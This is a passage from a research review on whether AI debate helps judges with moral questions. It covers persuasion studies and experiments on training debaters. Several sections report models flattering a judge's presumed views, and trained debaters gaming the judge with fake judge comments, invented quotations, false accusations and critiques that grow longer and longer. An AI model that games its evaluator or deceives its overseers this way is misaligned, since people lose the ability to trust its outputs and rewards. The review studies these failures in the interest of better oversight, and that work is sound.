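Liu and colleagues could classify the reasons that 242 of their judges gave after their verdicts. The 56 who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while the rest were right 46% of the time. The researchers suggest that judges might do better if someone directed their attention to such evidence.

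Most of this gap comes from one story, in which a guest steals a necklace at a party. The thief's pointed heels left marks in the carpet, but the innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with pockets large enough to hide the necklace. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, and the others 25%. In another story, about a missing quarterback, those who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others (63% against 76%). In the two hardest stories, hardly anyone cited it. So the 77% partly reflects which stories had a useful physical clue. Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect judges from style, since those who did so still sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time.

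The necklace story still shows why a clue like the heel marks is valuable. The colonel's pockets make his guilt easy to imagine, but they don't explain the marks. A moral debate has clues like this only in its factual parts, such as the trial report in the hospital case. When the judge has to weigh extra years against an equal chance, he has only each side's account of why its consideration matters more, and he can easily mistake a vivid account for a strong one.

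A contradiction may be the best available substitute. Nine of Liu and colleagues' judges relied on an inconsistency in a character's story, and all nine were right. Eight of the nine had judged manipulated debates, and only two of those eight sided with the manipulated debater. All nine had read the easiest story, so this is only weak evidence. Moral debates can also produce contradictions, for example when cross-examined copies of Alice disagree about whether an unread signature counts as consent. Researchers could test whether judges who see such a contradiction are less easily swayed by length and jargon.

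## What happens when the question debated is a moral one?

Intelligence Squared US holds live debates in which two teams of human experts argue over a motion, including moral ones such as abolishing the death penalty or admitting 100,000 Syrian refugees. The audience votes before and after, and the team that gains more votes wins. A team whose support rises from 20% to 35% therefore beats one whose support rises from 60% to 62%. This scoring accounts for the audience's initial views, but it measures how many people a team persuaded, not whether the team was right.

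### Winning over a live audience

Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, studied 108 of these debates. They looked for words that one team introduced during the open discussion and the other team then used at least twice, and found about ten per debate. Winning teams adopted more of their opponents' words than losing teams did (p < 0.01).

They usually did so to disagree. In a debate about whether millennials "don't stand a chance", one team said that young people had an advantage as "digital natives". The other team, which won the debate, replied that an older generation had founded the companies that made young people digital natives. Three annotators read a sample of 50 such words in context. They rejected 13 and couldn't classify four. In 26 of the other 33, they judged that the opposing team was challenging the point.

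This is mildly encouraging for AI debate, which depends on judges noticing when one side answers the other. But counting borrowed words doesn't distinguish good rebuttals from bad ones. Even combined with several related measures, such as how far each team moved away from its own opening points, the count predicted the winner only 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 60% for applause and laughter.

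In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tried to separate what the debaters said from how they said it. They used 118 debates from the same series. A program divided each debate into about 14 topics, such as the execution of innocent people, and a statistical model labelled each topic as strong or weak for each side. With those labels and many features of style, the model picked the winner 73.7% of the time. With style alone, the figure was 66.1%, a difference of nine debates.

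The model wasn't told which topics were strong, so it inferred the labels that best fitted the way winning and losing teams talked. Strong topics tended to come with the word "we" and with words for sadness and disgust, while weak ones came with "you" and with joyful words. A "strong" topic is therefore one that debaters discuss the way winners do, which is a measure of persuasiveness. For example, Wang and colleagues expect the execution of innocent people to help opponents of the death penalty, and "the gory details of a murder" to help its supporters. Those details could move an audience whether or not they are a good reason for an execution.

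The researchers also asked three people to rate the topics in 20 debates without knowing who had won. Of the topics that made sense to them, the raters called 44.4% strong for the winning side and 30.1% strong for the losing side. This is better evidence that content matters, because the ratings didn't depend on the vote. However, the raters agreed only modestly, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also rated only overall strength, so a rater could have called an argument strong because it was true, relevant or moving.

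The model rated 31% of topics as strong for both sides. In the debate about Syrian refugees, one team said that eight out of ten of the Syrians its organisation had resettled found work within six months. The other said that resettling a family in the United States costs about 13 times as much as resettling it closer to home. Both claims could be true. The teams disagree about how much each should count, and the vote can't show whether the audience weighed them correctly.

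### Voters who share a debater's politics

*Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) uses a much larger dataset, which also includes information about each voter. It contains 67,315 written debates and 198,759 votes from debate.org, a site where users debated each other and other users judged them. Voters recorded their opinion before and after a debate and awarded points for convincing arguments, reliable sources, conduct and spelling. Many users also listed their politics, religion and views on controversial issues.

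Durmus and Cardie tried to predict individual votes from the language of the debate, including its length, politeness, pronouns and rhetorical questions, and from how closely the voter's ideology and opinions matched each debater's. To predict how voters awarded points, they used debates between a liberal and a conservative. To predict changes of mind, they used debates between people of different religious outlooks, such as an atheist and a Christian, and counted only voters who had changed their position.

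| What they predicted | Always guessing the commoner result | Language | Match with the voter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, political debates | 50.9% | 59.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| Points, all subjects | 51.8% | 56.9% | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| Changes of mind, religious debates | 56.1% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| Changes of mind, all subjects | 57.3% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 65.7% |

In political debates, knowing which debater shared a voter's ideology was enough to predict four out of five votes. Adding the debaters' language improved the prediction by only 1.4 points. Language alone could not have predicted more than 75.4% of votes correctly, because it gives the same prediction for every voter in a debate, and voters often disagreed about who had won.

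Durmus and Cardie conclude that prior beliefs matter more than language, but the lower half of the table supports this much less clearly than the upper half. Among people who changed their minds, a shared outlook predicted the result about as well as language did. Prior beliefs may have more effect on who gets credit for arguing well than on who changes anyone's mind. But the upper rows concern politics and the lower rows religion, so the topic could also explain the difference.

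The 80% figure also doesn't prove that the voters were unreasonable. Someone who already accepts a conservative's premises has a reason to find the conservative's argument better, as with Atkinson and Bench-Capon's audiences, which rank values differently. Some of the effect may have been loyalty, since voters could see the debaters' profiles. The language measures counted exclamation marks and questions but couldn't tell whether a conclusion followed from its premises, so sound reasoning could have influenced voters without improving the predictions. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) adds that on debate.org the debaters' politics, competence, rhetoric and arguments can all vary together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

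*An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022), a later analysis of online debates, also found that the audience's prior beliefs strongly influenced the results. Abortion, gay marriage and progressive taxation were among the most polarising topics. This suggests that hiding the debaters' identities won't be enough in AI debate, because a judge in a debate about abortion, for example, can still tell which side is "theirs" from the answer it defends.

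### AI debaters on 145 questions

The debate format can change how AI systems treat a moral question. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested language models on questions on which people have no consensus. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but much more likely to take a side when they acted as debaters or judges. So an AI debate may produce a firm verdict partly because the rules require one.

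*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test so far of the founders' proposal to try debate on value-laden questions. The test used no human judges, unlike the experiments on unfamiliar science that the same group published a year later.

The researchers began with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions and kept the 145 for which rewording the question didn't change any of four AI models' answers. This filter probably removed many of the hardest cases. Nearly everyone would agree on some of the remaining questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe or whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications. Others are harder, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a struggling student who needs to pass, or whether a doctor should perform a life-saving operation knowing that the patient's insurance won't cover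 it and that the doctor will have to pay for the supplies.

The experiment had four main steps:

1. The researchers asked each model every question several times, insisted on a clear answer, and recorded the answer it gave most often.
2. They described a judge whose character conflicted with that answer, and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. For example, if a model had put duty above revenge, the researchers described a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes.
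3. The models debated for three rounds, with about 200 words per turn. Every model faced every other. In some debates they spoke in turn. In others they wrote each round at the same time, and each model argued both sides.
4. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner. The researchers told it to be objective and gave it no character to play.

The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers also ran consultancies with the same questions and models.

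**Choosing a side.** After reading a description of the judge, the models often switched from their earlier answer to the one the judge would supposedly favour. They rarely switched without the description (p < 0.0001 for the difference). The prospect of an opponent didn't reliably prevent switching. Claude and Gemini switched less often when they had an opponent, but the two OpenAI models switched more often.

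This matters because, under Irving and colleagues' rules, debaters choose their own answers, and training shapes that choice. If the answer most likely to win is the one the judge already favours, training will teach the system to tell judges what they want to hear, which is the fault debate was meant to correct. But Carro and colleagues did no training, and they told their models that the goal was to convince the judge. Their experiment shows that the models tried to appeal to the judge's convictions, but it can't show whether this wins debates, because the judge never held the views in the description.

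When debaters took turns, the second speaker had an advantage. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates, and in five of the six pairings the second speaker won far more than the 145 or so expected by chance. The second speaker can respond to what the opponent has just said and also has the last word.

All four models won more often when they defended the answer they had given before the debates. The same was true in consultancy.

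The researchers then took arguments from the debates and showed them in pairs to another AI judge, GPT-5-chat. The same model had written both arguments in each pair, one for its earlier answer and one against it. GPT-5-chat wasn't told which was which, and it more often rated the argument against the model's answer as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). The models had nevertheless won more debates when arguing for their earlier answers.

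### Is it harder to argue against your own answer?

Carro and colleagues take the higher win rate as support for debate's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They reason that lying means defending something you believe to be false, so a model that argues against its own earlier answer is lying in this sense, and if it loses more often, lying is harder.

However, the same result could appear even if the models argued equally well for both sides. Suppose all four debaters say that a judge shouldn't take a bribe, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picks that side 85% of the time, whoever defends it. Every debater will then win 85% of the time when it defends its own answer and 15% of the time when it argues against it. The difference comes entirely from which side the debater is defending, not from its sincerity.

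The data suggest that something like this happened. Carro and colleagues checked how often the judge gave its more common verdict on each question, across all the debaters who argued it:

| Format | Verdicts per question | Share agreeing with the more common verdict | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | about 64% |
| Debate, taking turns | 12 | 85.9% | about 61% |
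| Debate, writing at the same time | 24 | 84.5% | about 58% |

The coin-toss figures are above 50% because one side usually comes out slightly ahead by luck, but the real figures are much higher. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial part. Another explanation is that one side had the better case, as it surely does on bribery. Either way, it mattered a great deal which side a debater was on, and the models' earlier answers may just have matched the side that was easier to defend. All five models in these debates learned from similar text and similar human ratings, so they probably share many moral views.

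GPT-5-chat's ratings fit this explanation too. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, although we might expect the honest arguments to be better if honest arguing were easier. But a debater who defends an unpopular side also has more to explain. A debater who recommends taking a bribe has to find some evidence, while "Don't take the bribe" hardly needs an argument. If the judge prefers the popular side from the start, the debater with the more detailed case will still often lose.

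Treating a model's earlier answer as the honest one is also a problem, because Irving and colleagues' claim is about falsehoods, and a model can sincerely give a wrong answer. If every model had learned from its training data that a wife ought to obey her husband, the models would argue for this "honestly" and a judge trained on the same data would agree. The experiment would again show that models are more persuasive when they are sincere, even though debate would be reinforcing a shared prejudice.

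A better test would have two models defend the same side of a question against the same opponent, when only one of them had given that answer beforehand. If that sincere model won more often, after allowing for its general debating skill, the result couldn't be explained by that side being easier to defend. Asking the judge for its answer before any debate would also help, but Carro and colleagues leave that, and the use of human judges, to future work. Even a clear result would show only that sincerity is persuasive, not whether the sincere side is right.

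### The same quarrels in a different order

Two other studies had AI models discuss everyday moral dilemmas in what the papers call debates, though neither used a judge. The models gave their own verdicts and could revise them after reading each other's reasons, so the studies show how much a moral verdict depends on how the exchange is organised.

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had models debate posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a quarrel and strangers say who was at fault. From 3,272 recent posts, they chose the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. The models chose among five verdicts, including that the post's author was at fault, that the author wasn't, and that nobody was. Each debate continued until the models agreed or had completed four rounds.

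When two models answered at the same time, they often agreed at once. When they didn't, some gave way much more than others:

| Models | Agreed in the first round | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

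GPT-4.1 seemed firm when the models answered simultaneously, changing its verdict in only six of 1,000 cases against Gemini. But when the models answered in turn, it was the most compliant of the three. First-round agreement between Claude and GPT-4.1 was nearly 90% when Claude answered first, compared with 66% when neither could see the other's verdict and only 40% when GPT-4.1 answered first.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate each AI's tendency to repeat its own verdict from its tendency to copy another's. The odds that GPT-4.1 would give a verdict were about eight times higher if it had already given that verdict, and about nine times higher if it had seen another model give it earlier in the same round. The effect of seeing another model's verdict was about fivefold for Gemini and almost absent for Claude.

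The order in which the models spoke could change who got the blame. On its own, GPT-4.1 cleared the author of the post in about 80% of cases, much more often than the other two models did. When all three discussed the cases, with GPT-4.1 speaking first and Claude last, more than 70% ended with the author cleared. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

These results bear on two of the checks that researchers can use without an answer key. The first, seeing whether verdicts settle, can mislead. The three-way discussions nearly always ended in agreement, often after a single round, but much of that agreement came from models copying whoever spoke earlier. The second, which Kovařík and Carey suggest, is to swap the order of the speakers. This showed that the verdicts were unstable without anyone needing to know who was at fault.

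The models' reasons changed along with their verdicts. Another AI model labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT-4.1 more often cited personal boundaries and autonomy, while Claude and Gemini more often cited empathy or constructive dialogue. The overlap between two models' values rose by 30% to 60% when they disagreed but later agreed, and by 6% to 17% when they never agreed. Persuasion could explain this pattern, but so could a model copying its partner's reasoning as well as its verdict.

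Instructions made some difference. Models told to prioritize convincing their opponent changed their verdicts less and agreed less often. Models told to value agreement as much as correctness changed their verdicts more often but didn't agree any more often. The researchers ran each discussion only once, with models that are now well out of date, so the figures for particular models matter less than the size of the effects.

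### Giving the debaters a character

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied the identities assigned to AI debaters. (This is a different team from the one that tested style with detective stories.) They used 131 quarrels between people in some kind of relationship that had evenly divided human raters. They wrote 500 characters that differed in age, gender, country, social class, politics and personality, and told four AI models to answer as those characters. Each character rated who was to blame, from 1 (the narrator) to 5 (the others). Pairs who disagreed then argued for up to five turns.

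Politics and personality affected the ratings most. Characters on the authoritarian right blamed the narrator most, and those on the libertarian left least. Libertarian characters were also more likely to reach agreement with an opponent, as were characters with open and agreeable personalities. But agreement usually requires someone to concede, and the personalities that agreed most often also tended to be easier to persuade. Getting an opponent to agree is therefore poor evidence that a debater's argument was good.

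The models changed their verdicts even more when the researchers told them to take a different point of view. GPT-4o gave an average rating of 2.72 as an outsider, 3.30 when told to imagine being the narrator and 1.82 as the narrator's opponent. Just reversing the order of the two possible answers moved another model, LLaMA-4-Maverick, from 2.71 (slightly blaming the narrator) to 3.05 (roughly neutral).

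The models also became more confident during the debates, whether or not they had changed their minds, as measured by the probability they gave to their chosen rating. If confidence rises after every exchange, a judge can't use it to tell which exchanges contained a good argument.

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, speaking order made no significant difference to confidence or to how often the models agreed. This seems to conflict with Sachdeva and van Nuenen's results, perhaps because both sides had already given a rating before the discussion began. In the Reddit experiment, the second speaker could see the other's verdict before committing to one, and that is when GPT-4.1 and Gemini tended to copy. The studies mostly used different models, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, members of a panel of AI judges should each record a verdict before seeing anyone else's. The drawback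 is that GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed a verdict it had already given, even when the other model offered a reason to.

We can't learn much about people from either study. A model playing a 60-year-old conservative may be reproducing a stereotype, and the researchers acknowledge that their characters can carry biases from the training data. In both studies, a discussion also counted as successful when the models agreed, and nobody checked whether the final verdict was better than the first.

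### What human judges have done so far

People have judged AI debates about Covid-19, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, and about unfamiliar science, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, but those questions had known answers. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which people decide who won an AI debate on a moral or philosophical question and the researchers test whether the debate improved their judgment. A small or recent one would be easy to miss. Several experiments come close:

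| Debaters | Question | Who responded | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Moral and political | People | Votes and changes of opinion |
| AI | Factual | People | Correct verdicts |
| AI | Moral | AI | Wins, agreement and rated quality |
| AI | Contested statements | People | Changes of opinion |

The last row describes part of *Bias in the Mirror* (2024). Participants answered 16 questions on eight topics by rating how far they agreed with a statement, from −10 to 10. They then read a debate between copies of one language model and rated the statement again, with instructions to adjust their score if one side had persuaded them. Debates that the researchers deliberately biased had less effect on people, apparently because signs such as one side hesitating or stammering made the bias obvious. That is a little reassuring, but a capable debater would hide its bias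 better. A rating that moves from −4 to 3 shows that the debate changed someone's opinion, but not whether the new opinion is better.

*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) also used a human audience, recruited online, who reported how their attitudes changed after each stage of a debate. The aim was to build a more persuasive debater. The researchers asked two expert debaters how polarising each of 52 motions was, and kept 13 of the less polarising ones. This selection makes sense for comparing debaters, but it leaves out the questions on which judges' convictions are strongest.

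Experiments in which an AI argues unopposed show why the missing experiment, with an opponent, would be worth running. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older adults judged two versions of the trolley problem, one about switching the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person and the other about pushing someone off a footbridge. A language model then argued against each participant's answer, and more than 30% of the participants completely reversed their judgment. The study had no comparison with human arguments, so the effect may not be specific to AI, but it shows that people can change a moral judgment after reading a single counterargument. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examines a related danger, that a model which always argues from one moral theory could shift people's moral leanings for weeks and affect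 their real decisions.

Researchers could turn the trolley experiment into a debate by adding a second model that answers the first. Suppose 30 people in 100 reverse their judgment after the counterargument. If 25 of them return to their original answer after the reply, and some change again after the next one, the participants are mostly following the last speaker. If most of the 30 keep their new answer through several replies, whichever side speaks last, the counterargument has at least survived criticism. To find out whether it was also sound, the researchers would need a further test. For example, they could plant a known fallacy in some of the arguments and check whether the opponent exposed it and whether the participants then changed their minds.

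## Does training systems to win debates make their arguments sounder?

In most AI debate experiments, researchers prompt a finished model to argue, so it argues about as well as it already could. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. This puts much more pressure on the judge, because training changes the model, over thousands of debates, towards whatever wins. The model could become a sounder debater or a more manipulative one, depending on what the judge rewards.

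### The training loop

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems with a loop like this:

1. The model plays Alice and writes a solution. It reasons privately first, so the others see only the finished text.
2. The same model, with different instructions, plays Bob and criticises the solution.
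3. A smaller model, the judge, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is her share of the votes, and Bob gets the rest. If she wins six of the eight, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that the better-rewarded responses become more likely in each role. The judge stays the same, and the loop starts again.

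Training rewards critiques that convince the judge, without checking them against the right answer. Suppose the model writes eight critiques of a correct solution. In seven, it concedes that the solution is correct, and these receive almost no reward. In the eighth, it claims in capital letters that the solution is based on a misreading of the problem, and the judge believes it. Training then makes critiques like the eighth more common, even though the model had no intent to deceive.

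Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. Kovařík and Carey described it in 2019 as finding a "bug" in the human judge. They added that debaters might use bribes or threats, which would work if the judge believed them, even if the debaters couldn't carry them out.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an early test of debate training by Arnesen and colleagues, used questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Over the course of training, the debaters' win rate against versions saved at other stages rose from 31% to 67%, and the AI judge's verdicts became more accurate. The debaters' new strategies also worked on GPT-4o, which hadn't been trained to judge debates, so they weren't just exploiting one judge's quirks. But the researchers assigned the answers that debaters defended,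 and half of those answers were wrong. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether training leads a system to choose better answers, as Irving and colleagues wanted.

### When a critic makes the reward more accurate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tests the rewards that training would use, but doesn't train any models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had strong models solve 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and neither the solver nor the critic had to defend a position it judged wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the solver argued for its solution without a critic.

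Each score below is the average of how well the judge recognised correct solutions and how well it recognised incorrect ones, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change with debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
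| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is the right kind of improvement for training, because approving a wrong solution reinforces a model's flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

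Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely noting the disagreement. The two pairs that failed met neither condition. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs can't establish a general rule. In a later summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) add mathematics problems and report that debate helps when the judge is above some threshold of ability. A commenter on the summary pointed out that a critic might miss the same errors as a judge from the same family of models, and every pair in the table comes from a single family.

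This condition is hard to apply to value questions. We can tell which of two models is better at spotting faulty programs by running the programs, but we have no such test for ranking critics of moral answers. Individual objections are also harder to check. A critic of a program can name an input that breaks it, and the judge can trace what happens. If a critic says that selling patients' records exploits the patients, the judge can only consider whether it seems exploitative.

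### Two training runs on mathematics

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with training against the same judge without a critic. They knew the answers to the problems but used them only to score the results, except in a third run that rewarded correct answers directly:

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | Fell |
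| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% | Held steady |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and mostly repeated her steps. With a critic, these tricks didn't come to dominate, though Alice still relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

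Debate raised the best accuracy by only about two points, or 45% of the gap between using the judge's rewards and using known answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate's stability matters more than this gain. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if training continues too long.

Bob's behaviour was less reassuring. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. His instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, but she learned during training to ignore this and solve the problems. In both cases the reward influenced behaviour more than the instruction did,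 so telling debaters to be honest gives little protection if the judge rewards something else.

The success also depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words for critiques. In early runs without this limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply helped the judge considerably, though she learned to use bold type, capitals and accusations.

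Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found a more severe version of the same problem. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, on easier mathematics problems. With a critic and a weak judge, its solutions became more accurate than when it trained without a critic, but less accurate than when it trained with known answers. The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language. In longer debates, it first said that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

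The solutions could still improve because training compares attempts at the same problem. Even a judge that accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones gives correct solutions a higher reward on average. The results cover only one training run for each combination of rules and judge, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic.

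Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debates, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word. They suggest penalising the critic when the solver shows that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make debate robust or whether new tricks would keep appearing. On a moral question, someone would also have to decide which objections are spurious, and people may disagree about that as much as about the original question.

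### Does the critic need training?

Debate is supposed to work because both sides improve together. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, tested this without training by having a model write many solutions and critiques, then selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting for the judge's approval produced solutions that were more likely to win but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic prevented this. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference.

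Kenton and colleagues, however, report that critics not trained alongside the solver were no better than no critic. Different methods may explain the disagreement. Selection can only pick from what a model already writes, whereas a model in training can learn new tricks that an unchanging critic can't counter.

A follow-up to the 2018 pixel experiment, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026), also suggests that the opponent helps mainly by limiting how much the other side can exploit the judge. As the AI systems became stronger against an unchanging judge, the judge's accuracy fell in consultancies and stayed level in debates. But debate was barely better than averaging the judge's guesses over random sets of pixels. It seemed to prevent exploitation without doing much to narrow disagreements to something the judge could settle. This could be good news for moral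 debates, which often can't be narrowed that way.

None of these results directly shows that trained systems argue more soundly. In mathematics, researchers scored the final answers, but Kenton and colleagues note that a model can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Solutions became more accurate, while many of the critics' arguments became less honest. Value questions have no final answer to score, so the quality of the argument matters even more.

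### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Random mistakes by a judge do limited damage in training. If a judge picks the better of two arguments 60% of the time and errs at random otherwise, the better argument wins about 600 of 1,000 similar debates, so training still favours it. But if the judge has a moral blind spot that makes the worse argument look better every time, the worse argument wins all 1,000, and more training makes the system worse.

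The same distinction determines whether a panel of judges helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that Condorcet's theorem assumes competent judges whose errors are independent. If five such judges are each right 60% of the time, the possible majorities for the right answer are:

| Judges who are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| Three | 34.6% |
| Four | 25.9% |
| Five | 7.8% |
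| Any majority | 68.3% |

Now suppose the five judges make no random errors, but all of them think animals' pain doesn't matter. Assume for this example that it does, and that 40% of the questions they face depend on it. Each judge is still right 60% of the time. But they are all wrong about the same questions, so the majority is also right only 60% of the time.

Different blind spots among judges are much less harmful than shared ones. If five judges are each blind to a different fifth of the questions, each is right 80% of the time, but only one is wrong on any given question, so the majority is always right. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the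 risk.

There is evidence that voting can help human judges, and some evidence that it doesn't correct mistakes AI judges share. Carro and colleagues found that when most copies of one model on a panel held the same mistaken belief, voting preserved the mistake, and using seven judges instead of three brought no reliable improvement. But their debaters argued for assigned statements and weren't trained to search for claims that would fool the whole panel.

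On moral questions, it is hard to know whether a jury is diverse in the right way, because people of different ages, religions and politics may still share the prejudices of their time. Judges may also disagree because they have different values, not because some are mistaken. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute list biased judgement and contested values as separate obstacles to human supervision. A vote can cancel out independent mistakes, but when values differ it only shows which values are more common.

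### Debaters who seek out the blind spot

In the animal example, the blind spot affected a fixed 40% of questions. Debaters can change that share, because they choose which part of a dispute reaches the judge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) gives this as a reason a low error rate on ordinary questions isn't enough. A judge might be wrong about only 1 ordinary question in 100, but if trained debaters steer every dispute towards questions like that one, the judge could be wrong nearly every time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that in AI-written research, optimisation concentrates mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

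The institute's post proposes a partial remedy. Suppose developers believe the judge is wrong about at most 1% of questions, but don't know which ones. The rules then let Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, overrule the judge on any 1% of questions he chooses. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of answers, so the judge's real errors probably aren't the reason she won. The 1% has to be a share of some defined set of questions, so developers would need to know what kinds of questions debates lead to.

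The rule would reject many moral arguments, including correct ones. In the hospital case, Bob could overrule the judge's single answer about whether 30 extra years outweigh an equal chance. He would then win even if Alice was right.

A commenter asked how anyone could check the error rate on questions with no known answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers to compare with. This could expose careless moral judgments, but experts may share a prejudice with everyone else. Another reply was to raise the tolerance for error until debates stop being useful, then lower it slightly. That bases the tolerance on how much error debates can tolerate and still be useful, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

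The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research priorities, includes "moral blind spots" among the systematic errors that researchers should reduce. It also assumes that an AI system's outputs have a true quality that someone could know in theory. Researchers who doubt that this holds for answers to moral questions would need another way to explain why a moral blind spot is an error.

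### Would an opponent expose manipulation on a value question?

Training systems to win debates might make their arguments sounder because many persuasive tricks can be recognized without knowing the subject. Someone who knows no mathematics can still see that a solution contains a fake comment from the judge. In a debate about euthanasia, an opponent could point out the same trick, along with invented statistics, false quotations and appeals to fear. Because the opponent is rewarded for doing so, developers don't have to think of every trick in advance. Training on approval without an opponent provides no such incentive. Kenton and colleagues' results show that a critic can keep a weaker judge useful under heavy pressure, but they don't show exactly how.

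But Bob earns points when the judge accepts something as a flaw, whether or not it is one. As Liu and colleagues note, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. If the judge thinks animals' pain doesn't matter, a Bob who keeps raising it will lose, and he will learn in training to stop. Alice and Bob may then argue vigorously about the price of meat without mentioning the animals.

Training a debater to convince a judge of the truth is hard even in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues gave one debater the extra help of known answers during training. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones quite well, but made slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. They expect the problem to be worse for value judgments, where persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder to distinguish from sound ones. They say their most critical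 open question is whether debate's benefits carry over to subjects without checkable answers.

Judge hacking might carry over to new questions more easily than the benefits of training do. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the model's mathematical ability transferred to new problems less well than its ability to convince the judge. They suggest that a judge tends to make the same errors on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If a developer used the same judge for mathematics and ethics, a model could learn to exploit the judge's errors in one subject and then exploit them in the other.

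### Signs that would remain without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues detected judge hacking by comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. Developers training on moral questions would see only the rising rewards, but they could still watch for some of the side effects:

- One role wins nearly every debate.
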